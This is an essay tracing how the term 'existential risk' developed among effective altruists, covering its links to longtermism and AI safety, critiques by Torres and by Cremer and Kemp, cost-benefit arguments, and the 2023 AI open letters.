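Effective altruists had a method for deciding which risks to work on, and it favoured AI. Beard and Torres describe its three criteria as how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. A hazard that is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe can rank above a more likely one if it is more neglected, because extra money usually achieves more in a field with a few dozen people than in one with thousands. According to Beard and Torres, many effective altruists therefore put AI safety ahead of nuclear security and climate change, without necessarily believing that AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

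Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with giving financial and intellectual support to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and with helping to found CSER, the Future of Life Institute and, in 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They think these resources may be the movement's most significant contribution to the study of existential risk.

But some of the people who directed the money had doubts about the term. In January 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, discussed existential risk with Yudkowsky and others. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, published the transcript (Open Philanthropy, 2014). Karnofsky drew a graph of human progress, with a line falling back towards zero to represent a global catastrophe. He said that the difference between such a catastrophe and an existential risk "should not be considered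 a huge deal", and that it was "incredibly speculative" to say which disasters belonged in which group.

Karnofsky was playing down the distinction on which Bostrom's concept rests. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit says most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because only the second destroys the rest of human history. The comparison assumes the surviving 1% would recover. If they might not, or if nobody can tell in advance which disasters people would recover from, a funder has less reason to separate the two kinds of risk, as Karnofsky suggested.

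Some people funded work on AI without using Bostrom's term, "existential risk". Open Philanthropy used the broader term "global catastrophic risks" for this part of its work, and its staff interviewed Bostrom in May 2015 for an investigation of those risks. The title of GiveWell's page on AI mentions only "potential risks".

### The 2015 conference

The public learned the short form, "x-risk", through a news story about effective altruists. Dylan Matthews's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015) reported on Effective Altruism Global, a conference they held at a Google campus in California from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Matthews admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming, but worried that it was becoming a way of funding computer science research "to forestall an artificial intelligence–provoked apocalypse". Several attendees had told him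 that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Word Spy quotes a sentence from that year, apparently from the same report, about a conference "dominated by talk of existential risks, or X-risks".

Other outlets spread the story within days. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted passages in which Matthews retold Bostrom's calculation about future lives and wrote of "X-risk advocates" and "X-risk obsessives". By then the short form described a type of person as well as a type of danger. *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), a one-minute summary in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, mentions only one existential risk, "an artificial-intelligence apocalypse".

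Matthews had attended only one of that year's conferences. The Earthbound Report (2015), a blog, pointed out that there were three, and that the one in Melbourne had a whole session on parasitic worms. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people focused on AI were a minority in the movement. They noted that just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year for Google to education, development and renewable energy. They also rejected the "rounding error" remark and called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty.

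Hutchinson and her colleague tried to widen the term again. They described existential risks as "serious threats to human existence or prosperity" and said that climate change was the most publicised of them and probably the best researched. Their definition would include much that Bostrom's leaves out, since a threat to prosperity need not be permanent or nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom had classed moderate warming as endurable.

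MIRI had a different objection. Matthews had presented the case for AI safety as a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. MIRI answered that it thought the existential risk from AI was highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it, and that it would turn to other urgent research if it thought the risk very unlikely. MIRI's argument therefore needs evidence that disaster is probable, whereas an argument based on the size of the future can justify work on AI even if disaster is improbable.

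### "Longtermism"

Effective altruists at first had no settled name for the moral view that led many of them to focus on existential risk. According to the philosopher Crary (2023), Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers and founders of the movement, began to call it "longtermism". The usual date for the coinage is about 2017. Beard and Torres instead credit Nick Beckstead, who they say used the name in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Ord and MacAskill probably coined the word, though much of the argument probably came from Beckstead.

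Either way, "longtermism" is more than ten years newer than "existential risk". But many of the same people used both terms. Beckstead, for example, was the research analyst who interviewed Bostrom for Open Philanthropy in 2015.

The new name arrived as the movement was becoming rich. According to Crary, groups affiliated with effective altruism directed more than $400 million a year, with pledges in the tens of billions. These totals include work on global health and animal welfare, so we can't tell from them how much went to AI. In 2022 Matthews wrote in Vox that the movement had become more longtermist as it grew richer, and that this meant preventing existential risks. That October, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) explained longtermism with two examples of existential threats, first "a humanity-destroying AI revolt" and then international biological warfare.

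### One in ten and one in a thousand

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Bostrom had written in 2012 that estimates of 10% to 20% were fairly typical for all hazards combined, so Ord's figure for AI alone was within that range.

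By Ord's figures, reducing the risk from AI by just 1% of its size, from 10% to 9.9%, would lower the total existential risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, as much as removing the whole existential risk from climate change. AI was also the more neglected field. Someone who accepted these figures and the movement's criteria would therefore need a strong reason to choose climate change, for example that nobody knew how to reduce the risk from AI at all.

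Ord's figures are estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, so they do not mean that he expected AI to do a hundred times as much harm as climate change this century. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes his definition of such a catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and his explanation that very little of the potential remains afterwards. A climate disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and add nothing to his estimate if civilisation later recovered. Ord counted any point of no return within the hundred years, even if the destruction itself came later, so the slow pace of warming does not explain his low estimate for climate change.

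Both numbers are Ord's own judgements, not estimates from a record of past catastrophes. Journalists covering the 2015 conference had already treated AI as the typical existential risk, so they can't have got the idea from his numbers. Ord's ranking gave people who already held that view two figures to quote.

Like Bostrom, Ord counted some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes. He thought humanity could cause one by irrevocably giving up further technological progress, even if nobody suffered at the time. He compared this to parents who may lock in a terrible outcome for their child by choosing not to educate them. In 2015, he and Owen Cotton-Barratt had also proposed an opposite of existential risk, "existential hope". Beard and Torres describe it as an event that causes a large gain in the expected value of the future, such as the creation of a superintelligent machine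 that shares human values.

Few people used the vocabulary so carefully. The Convergence Analysis post says that people often write "existential risk" when they mean extinction, and sometimes when they mean the disaster itself. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, had written of a pandemic's chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this would be the chance that a pandemic causes a chance of disaster. The post recommends writing "extinction" when that is what is meant, which would avoid both jargon and confusion.

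### Why some researchers wanted "existential" back

While "existential risk" was narrowing towards AI, "AI safety" was becoming broader. People trying to stop self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians could say they worked on AI safety, and so could people worried about human extinction. Bostrom had already raised a version of this problem in *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), a set of notes published by Open Philanthropy. He hoped AI researchers would read the existing literature on safety and develop new ideas from it, which he said would be more useful than having them "rebrand their long-standing work as AI safety research".

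Bostrom made the remark in one sentence and did not accuse anyone in particular. But he had a practical reason to care what the money was for, since he expected research with near-term uses to find funding anyway and thought donors should concentrate on problems that would arise only with human-level or superintelligent machines. If both kinds of work have the same name, a donor who means to support work on those problems can end up funding near-term research instead.

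Two AI researchers, Andrew Critch at Berkeley and David Krueger in Montreal, called the second kind "existential safety" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Bostrom had already used the phrase in his 2013 paper for what people produce when they reduce existential risk, a good that markets undersupply. Critch and Krueger used it to name an aim for technical research on AI.

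They use "existential safety" to mean humanity's safety from extinction, a narrower sense than Bostrom's. They focus on extinction because it is relatively concrete, whereas thinking about the many other global catastrophes that AI might cause involves a lot of speculation, and because nearly everyone agrees that the survival of the species is important. Bostrom's futures of wasted potential are much harder to agree on.

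Critch and Krueger set out how existential safety relates to the rest of the field:

- The AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk, because their abilities and uses were too limited.
- Those systems did raise ordinary safety problems, and some solutions might carry over to more powerful systems. A method that worked on a car but failed on a far more capable machine could be worse than useless, because people would trust it.
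- Problems that people usually file under ethics, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, could become matters of existential safety if AI grew powerful enough to affect the whole world.

On this account, not all safety research counts as existential safety, and research on other topics can count too. Critch and Krueger ask how each of twenty-nine research directions might reduce the risk of extinction. The directions include work on explaining a system's decisions, on shutting systems down, and on ways for many people and many AI systems to share control. The two also discuss possible side effects of every direction, because none is guaranteed to help.

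They also avoid tying the danger to superintelligence. Their central concept is "prepotence". An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. They argue that AI could be prepotent without general reasoning or human-level intelligence. The social conditions they list that might lead to disaster include races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and "human enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines and lose their own abilities.

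Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to show that an AI catastrophe is likely, or that existential safety should override other ethical priorities. A researcher could therefore take up their agenda without accepting longtermism or Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. They kept the word "existential" even though they knew its reputation. They suggest that AI researchers had written little about existential risk partly because science fiction first made the idea popular and journalists still relied on those stories, which put some academics off. They propose moving past the shallow versions and being more analytical.

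### Arguments over the abbreviations

In October 2022, members of an online forum for effective altruists discussed whether extinction risk should have its own abbreviation. The person who started the discussion thought people used "x-risk" to mean extinction risk because they wanted something short, and suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) or "a-risk" (for annihilation) instead. "E-risk" was ambiguous, since "existential" also begins with e.

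One member saw nothing wrong with "x-risk", which was already well established. Another wanted it to keep meaning extinction, with "doom" as the broader word, but later added that they had forgotten the x stood for "existential" and had made the same mistake that was under discussion. Someone else suggested "safety from AGI doom" as a possible improvement on "AGI x-safety", meaning existential safety from artificial general intelligence.

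Other members objected to the whole project. One said people should use fewer abbreviations because they put up needless barriers for newcomers. Another suspected that a separate name for a subtype of existential risk was mostly a bid to make that subtype seem more important. He thought the existing term helped to exclude climate change, since plenty of life would survive it. But Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life and its prospects, so the survival of other species would not by itself rule climate change out. The person who had started the discussion replied that a new short form might help people be clearer without making them care more, but the members did not agree on a replacement.

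## The charge that the definition presupposes longtermism, from 2021

While effective altruists were discussing how to abbreviate the term, critics were attacking its definition. They charged that nobody can speak of existential risk without taking on longtermism. Their argument has four steps:

1. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, an existential risk is a risk that humanity will lose its potential, through extinction or in some other way.
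2. Bostrom and Ord describe that potential as a vast future of technologically enhanced beings spread across space.
3. To call something an existential risk is therefore to measure it against the loss of that future.
4. So people who use the term rank harms by how far they endanger that future, and they rank poverty, war and most climate change low.

Readers can check steps 1 and 2 against what two philosophers wrote. Quotations from Bostrom cannot settle steps 3 and 4, because those steps are about what everyone else means by the term.

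### Torres on climate change

The philosopher Émile Torres made the charge in July 2021 in an essay for *Current Affairs*, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'". Torres had spent several months as a visiting scholar at CSER, and later wrote a history of the field with Beard.

Torres began with Jaan Tallinn, who had told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Scientists think runaway warming is unlikely, but even without it they expect lethal heatwaves, famines, mass migration and wars. Torres asked how anyone could look at that list and not call it existential.

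A cynic might answer that Tallinn, with an estimated $900 million, would escape the worst of it. Torres thought the deeper reason was longtermism. Bostrom had classed moderate warming as endurable, and Ord had written that typical climate scenarios "would not destroy our potential". According to Torres, this potential involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonising the universe, and filling it with conscious beings living in computer simulations. On this account, longtermists consider a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people small by comparison.

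Torres illustrated the ranking with Bostrom's estimate that 10^23 biological humans could exist if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. One ten-trillionth of them is 10 billion people, so on a simple count, helping that fraction does more good than lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty. Torres also quoted Greaves and MacAskill, who had written that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers" when people evaluate actions.

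Torres objected to treating the creation of enormous numbers of new people as a goal that could outweigh the lives of existing people, but wrote that we should care equally about others whenever they live. In a second essay that year, in the magazine Aeon, Torres said that longtermists' idea of potential had three main components: transhumanism, expansion into space, and a moral view close to total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

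The climate example is weaker evidence for the charge than it seems. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and who uses "existential risk" for the risk that nobody survives, would agree with Tallinn if they expected ordinary warming to leave survivors. His remark depends on what he counts as an existential risk and what he thinks warming will do, and neither requires a view about posthumans. He would be relying on longtermism if he added that warming matters little because it isn't an existential risk, but he did not say that in the words Torres quoted.

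Defenders of longtermism replied similarly that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not excuse the murder. They added that they wanted society to spend more on climate change, but preferred to put their own money into problems that attracted far less funding. Torres had a better example of a ranking from the investor Peter Thiel, who said in 2014 that people were spending "way too much time thinking about climate change" and too little thinking about AI. Even so, Thiel could have ranked AI higher because he believed it was more dangerous or more neglected, without adding up the lives of future people.

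### Two definitions in use by 2015

Torres had raised problems with the definition six years earlier, while still advocating work on existential risk. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found two definitions in use, Bostrom's and one that made an existential risk simply a risk of human extinction. Torres thought the second was more common. CSER's website, for example, described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

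The extinction definition has objective criteria, since a species either survives or does not. Torres called Bostrom's definition "thoroughly normative", meaning that nobody can apply it without deciding what is valuable. A transhumanist might think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to give up farming and industry, by returning to hunting and gathering. Others might measure progress by happiness, as the government of Bhutan does. Torres saw no fact that could settle which of these views is right.

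Both definitions also have odd implications in some cases. Under the extinction definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a wiser and kinder species. Torres called this the problem of good extinction.

In the problem of bad extinction, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copies make themselves superintelligent, kill all humans, and build a rich civilisation across the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, on a transhumanist view, fulfilled its potential. Under Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, although Torres noted that Bostrom treats such an outcome as something to prevent.

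Torres tentatively proposed a third definition, a catastrophe that is terminal for everyone everywhere, now and in all later generations. "Everyone" would mean the current population or any future population "that we care about". This handles both cases, because people might welcome the wiser species as successors and would not welcome the extremist's copies. But the definition then depends even more openly on values, and it doesn't specify whose.

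Torres did not yet see this as a reason to abandon the term. In a 2016 article for IEET, Torres described existential risks as catastrophes that would annihilate humanity or "permanently compromise our quality of life". Someone could worry about a permanent loss of quality of life without hoping that humanity will settle other galaxies.

The 2015 article therefore counts against the third step of the later argument. Bostrom and Ord define existential risk by lost potential, but Torres had found that many people in the field used the term only for extinction, which doesn't require comparing anything with a posthuman future. Torres relied on an impression of the literature rather than a count, so the size of the majority is unclear.

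### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, made a more careful version of the charge. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, first circulated the paper at the end of 2021. They did not claim that everyone who uses the term is a longtermist. They argued that one outlook, which they named the "techno-utopian approach", had founded the field and still dominated it. They attributed three claims to it:

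- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous amounts of value, particularly because posthuman beings could live more fulfilling lives.
- It would be an existential catastrophe if humanity failed to realise this value or lost the capacity to realise it.
- People have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid such a catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

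Cremer and Kemp trace these claims to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers match more or less closely, much as countries can be capitalist in different ways. A writer who rejects one of the claims therefore does not refute Cremer and Kemp, but using an ideal type limits what they can conclude about any particular person who talks about existential risk.

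Cremer and Kemp ask readers to compare two futures. In one, a nuclear war soon kills everyone. In the other, people live sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme classes both as existential catastrophes, the first as extinction and the second as permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat them as morally equivalent. Putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't imply that they are equally bad, but Bostrom's rule maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, gives no reason to prefer the billion peaceful years, since neither future is okay by his definition.

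Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the values behind this scheme. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. Neither result directly shows what the public thinks about existential risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values decide which dangers matter and which remedies are justified, when the results would affect everyone.

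AI shows how the definition could affect policy. Ord rates it the largest existential risk of the century, yet Cremer and Kemp say that in *The Precipice* he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspect that he either thinks the technology is inevitable or wants it for what it could achieve. Not building dangerous AI is an obvious alternative for people who care only about preventing extinction, but those who think humanity must reach technological maturity would regard giving it up for ever as another kind of catastrophe.

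Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risk from the study of what is worth protecting. Some researchers would investigate what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, while others would investigate why extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are good. A scientist could then estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone without first deciding what humanity's potential is.

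They also think it is naive to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. Warming might contribute to famine and war, and so make extinction more likely even if heat alone could not kill everyone. They would ask how much warming adds to the total risk, including through such combinations. Someone who rejects longtermism could still make the mistake of looking only for a single hazard that could kill everyone. Part of the dispute over Tallinn's remark is therefore about how to model risk, and a different theory of value would not resolve that part.

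### A missing qualifier

Torres wrote that, within Bostrom's longtermist framework, "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Defenders of longtermism pointed out that the quoted sentence, from "Astronomical Waste," begins "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what follows from utilitarianism, a theory they said he does not hold.

They found that Torres had made a similar omission with another passage. Bostrom had called the collapse of global civilisation, if humanity later recovered, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, where Bostrom wrote that perhaps our moral and practical attitudes should simply treat both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

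These corrections make Torres's portrait of Bostrom less reliable, but they do not clear Bostrom of the charge of ranking causes. In his 2013 paper, he extended his argument beyond utilitarians, claiming that on "many theories of value" even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He also warned against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher and effective altruist, called this harsh language to use about donations to the global poor.

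The missing words matter more to the argument about the definition, because Bostrom needed a moral theory to get from "this would be an existential catastrophe" to "preventing it comes first". A person can accept his definition, reject utilitarianism, and give existential risk whatever priority their own moral views support. The fourth step of the critics' argument therefore does not follow from the third.

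### How open Ord's definition is

Ord defines humanity's potential as all the futures still open to us, and he does not ask anyone to choose among them yet. He wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a period of collective thinking about what to do with the future. On this definition, someone who hopes for a peaceful life on Earth and someone who hopes to settle the galaxy both have a reason to prevent extinction, because it would rule out both futures.

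Cremer and Kemp doubt that the definition is as neutral as it looks. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord dwells on settling space and on posthuman possibilities. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should agree, if a society without agriculture could have all three.

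They also argue that his plan is circular. It calls for humanity to remove the threats to its potential before the Long Reflection, but to work out what that potential is during the Long Reflection. Until humanity has worked that out, they say, nobody can know which threats to remove or when humanity is secure.

Cremer and Kemp concede that some cases are easy. An asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, and nearly everyone would agree that extinction is worth avoiding. Their objection is strongest when people survive. If every country agreed to ban superintelligent AI, the ban would not destroy any option in Ord's sense as long as later generations could repeal it. If they could never repeal it, a transhumanist might call the ban an existential catastrophe, while someone who feared the machines might call it a success. Applying Ord's definition here requires a judgement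 about which futures are worth keeping open.

Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's more explicit wording. Readers who dislike his idea of technological maturity can see it and reject it, but they may not notice the same values in an abstract word such as "potential". Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions don't specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last, before a danger counts as existential. So two researchers could agree on every fact about a danger and still classify it differently.

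### Fearing AI for the sake of the living

The simplest reply to the charge is that AI might kill the people now alive. Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and had just joined the AI company Anthropic, made this case in *Post 45* in February 2022 (Nanda, 2022). He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared significantly less about distant future people than about those alive today, and did not really identify as a longtermist. He thought this made basically no important difference to his work.

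Nanda thought two claims were enough to support most of what effective altruists did about such risks: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was probably 10% to 20%. He called the two claims "really weird" and said newcomers were right to doubt them, but he wanted people to argue about the claims themselves without first having to accept a philosophy about the far future.

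Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander proposed the same change of emphasis in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022). He complained that effective altruists often introduced AI by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and wrote that if you were under about 50, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". For talking to non-philosophers he preferred "existential risk", the term Torres had attacked for its philosophy, to "long-termism", because it did not require listeners to accept controversial assumptions.

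Commentators outside the movement also found this approach appealing. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?* said in its subheading that trying to curb existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

Philosophers have given other reasons that do not rely on the number of future lives. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. Ord himself wrote that the case for preventing existential catastrophe would be "tremendously important" even if it rested only on lives cut short.

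*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, gives what its author calls an "ultra-minimal argument" for worrying about AI safety. It starts from the premise that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that nobody can be confident it is more than ten years away. The author argues that philosophers who dismiss the danger must either be sure the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk, and finds both positions unreasonable. The first position concerns facts and the second concerns how to decide under uncertainty, so a critic could accept or reject either one without having any view on posthumans.

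### The same calculation with and without future people

A calculation shows how much the case changes when future people count. Suppose humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. That makes 10^16 future lives, a figure Bostrom used in 2013 as a conservative estimate. Now compare them with the 8 billion people alive today, and suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone:

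| Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10^-8. Multiplying it by 10^16 gives 100 million lives, and multiplying it by 8 billion gives 80. Counting future people therefore makes any reduction about 1.25 million times as valuable. The larger figures also assume that a life that would otherwise never begin counts as much as a life saved. Torres rejects that assumption, and someone who agrees with Torres can still use the middle column.

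Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 80 people alive today, which is no reason to reorganise the world. Completely removing the 1% risk in Nanda's argument would save an expected 80 million, more than five times the 15 million deaths he attributed to COVID-19.

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, noted that US agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that rate, the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so cutting its probability by one percentage point would be worth about $13 trillion. This calculation leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born.

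Shulman developed the argument with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper that later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They argue that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not depend on longtermism, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it. They also think one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots", since it would require the present generation to bear extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy.

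In the table, at $4 million a life, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth $320 million if only living people count. If 10^16 future people count equally, it is worth $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual economic output. No electorate would agree to pay that much for a change in risk too small to measure.

### Where longtermism makes a difference

Showing that AI risk deserves attention is easier than showing that it deserves more attention than anything else. Alexander compared a charity that was certain to lift a billion people out of poverty with an effort that had a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, each is worth 100 million lives, and someone who cares only about the present could choose either. A longtermist would try to prevent the war, because it would also keep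 all future generations from being born. Alexander doubted that people often face such choices.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post of August 2022, questioned this optimism. Alexander's figures imply that effective charities save a life for about $4,300, or about 230,000 lives for $1 billion. If only living people count, a billion-dollar AI safety programme would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points to match that. If 10^16 future people count as well, a cut of about two billionths of a percentage point is enough.

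A commenter on the post thought the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but that returns might fall to a tenth or a hundredth of that as spending grew. If the first billion cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, for example, it would save living people at an expected cost of $125 each. A hundredfold fall in returns would raise that cost to $12,500, and buying malaria nets would be better. The commenter still thought that governments should spend far more on existential risk than they do, and that common-sense ethics already includes concern for future generations without strong longtermism.

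Nanda had acknowledged that people could reasonably accept his argument and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming was an even bigger problem. When he shared the piece on the effective altruists' forum as *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, one reader replied that this concession reversed his conclusion. If the aim is to persuade someone to choose AI over poverty, the discussion of future generations may not be an "unnecessary distraction". This is a fair objection to his larger claim about what effective altruists should tell newcomers, but it does not affect his reasons for thinking AI is dangerous.

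MacAskill raised a different worry in a reply to Alexander. He feared that people who cared about AI only for the sake of the present generation might decide to build it faster if they thought the risk was small and expected a successful AI to give them "a digital immortality of bliss".

A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and only people now alive count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about sixteen months. On Bostrom's utilitarian calculation, the same cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Two people who agree about the danger and both call it existential could therefore disagree greatly about how long to wait.

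The claims people make about AI x-risk depend on longtermism to different degrees:

| Claim | Does it need longtermism? |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI might kill everyone alive | No. It is a claim about facts. |
| Governments should spend much more to prevent this | No, if the spending would reduce the risk enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. |
| Reducing AI risk should come before fighting malaria | Not always. It depends on the size of the reduction and its cost. |
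| Killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people | Usually, though someone might value humanity's survival for other reasons. |
| Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point outweighs saving a million living people | Yes, along with the view that creating lives counts like saving them. |
| A peaceful future without further technology would be a catastrophe | Yes, along with a view about which futures are best. |

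### What the word carries in ordinary use

Even if people can use the term "existential risk" without accepting longtermism, the critics could still be right about what the term conveys. One way to test this is to replace it with "risk of human extinction" and see whether the speaker's claim still holds.

Nanda makes the replacement himself, writing "x-risk" in his headings and "human extinction" when he explains his claims, and his argument is the same either way. He also says that the difference between extinction and the collapse of civilisation matters a lot to longtermists but less to him. Alexander's warning that AI might kill everyone you know also keeps its meaning after the replacement. But the term does depend on a theory of value when Ord says that permanently giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. If "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, his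 claim would be false, because people could live on for millions of years.

People ordinarily seem to use "existential risk" more as Nanda does than as Ord does. The definition Congress adopted in 2022 mentions only extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. This mistake suggests that the journalists have adopted his term without his theory of value.

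Alexander's advice therefore works for most listeners, even though it goes against Bostrom's definition, under which "existential risk" refers to the long-term future as much as "longtermism" does. "Extinction" would be a more exact word for someone who wants to warn people about their own deaths without bringing in humanity's potential.

Tallinn's remark about the climate gives a different result. "Climate change will not cause human extinction unless there is a runaway scenario" is a factual claim that many people could accept without offence. If the claim is worded with "existential risk" instead, listeners who take "existential" to mean "extremely serious" may hear that climate change is not extremely serious. This misunderstanding comes from the adjective's two meanings and would arise even if nobody had proposed longtermism. But it can have the effect Torres feared, because a speaker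 who only meant to classify a danger may seem to be dismissing it.

People may also connect the term with longtermists because longtermists use it so often. In 2023, Crary introduced "existential risks" as Bostrom's term, then listed the ones that longtermists consider most probable, beginning with AI. MacAskill, in his reply to Alexander, mentioned survey tests in which the educated public reacted better to "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk". The tests measured how people responded to the phrases, so they cannot show whether anyone was put off by longtermism itself, by the term's association with longtermists, or by the thought of extinction.

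## The word in public statements and official reports, 2023 to 2026

MacAskill's survey tests suggested that "existential risk" was not the best phrase for persuading the public. From 2023 onwards, researchers, company heads and governments published warnings about advanced AI. In the most prominent ones, they wrote of "extinction", "catastrophic" harm or "loss of control" rather than "existential risk". These terms mean different things, and the writers seldom explained their choice.

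### From "profound risks" to "extinction"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Future of Life Institute, 2023). More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization" or develop machine minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Being replaced could mean dying out or surviving with little say in anything.

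In the letter, the word "existential" appears only in signatories' affiliations and in a footnote. Several signatories worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Andrew Critch signed as the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The footnote, attached to the phrase "profound risks", lists research with "existential risk" or "X-risk" in its title, but it also lists a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models, and another on their ethical and social risks, so "profound" covered both kinds of worry. The letter uses the word "catastrophic" about other technologies that society had held back, such as human cloning.

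The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they said that they also cared about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. They did not say why they had written "profound" instead of "existential". Judging from the text, they may have chosen a broad word because the letter was about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the replacement of humanity.

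Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as other "societal-scale risks". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

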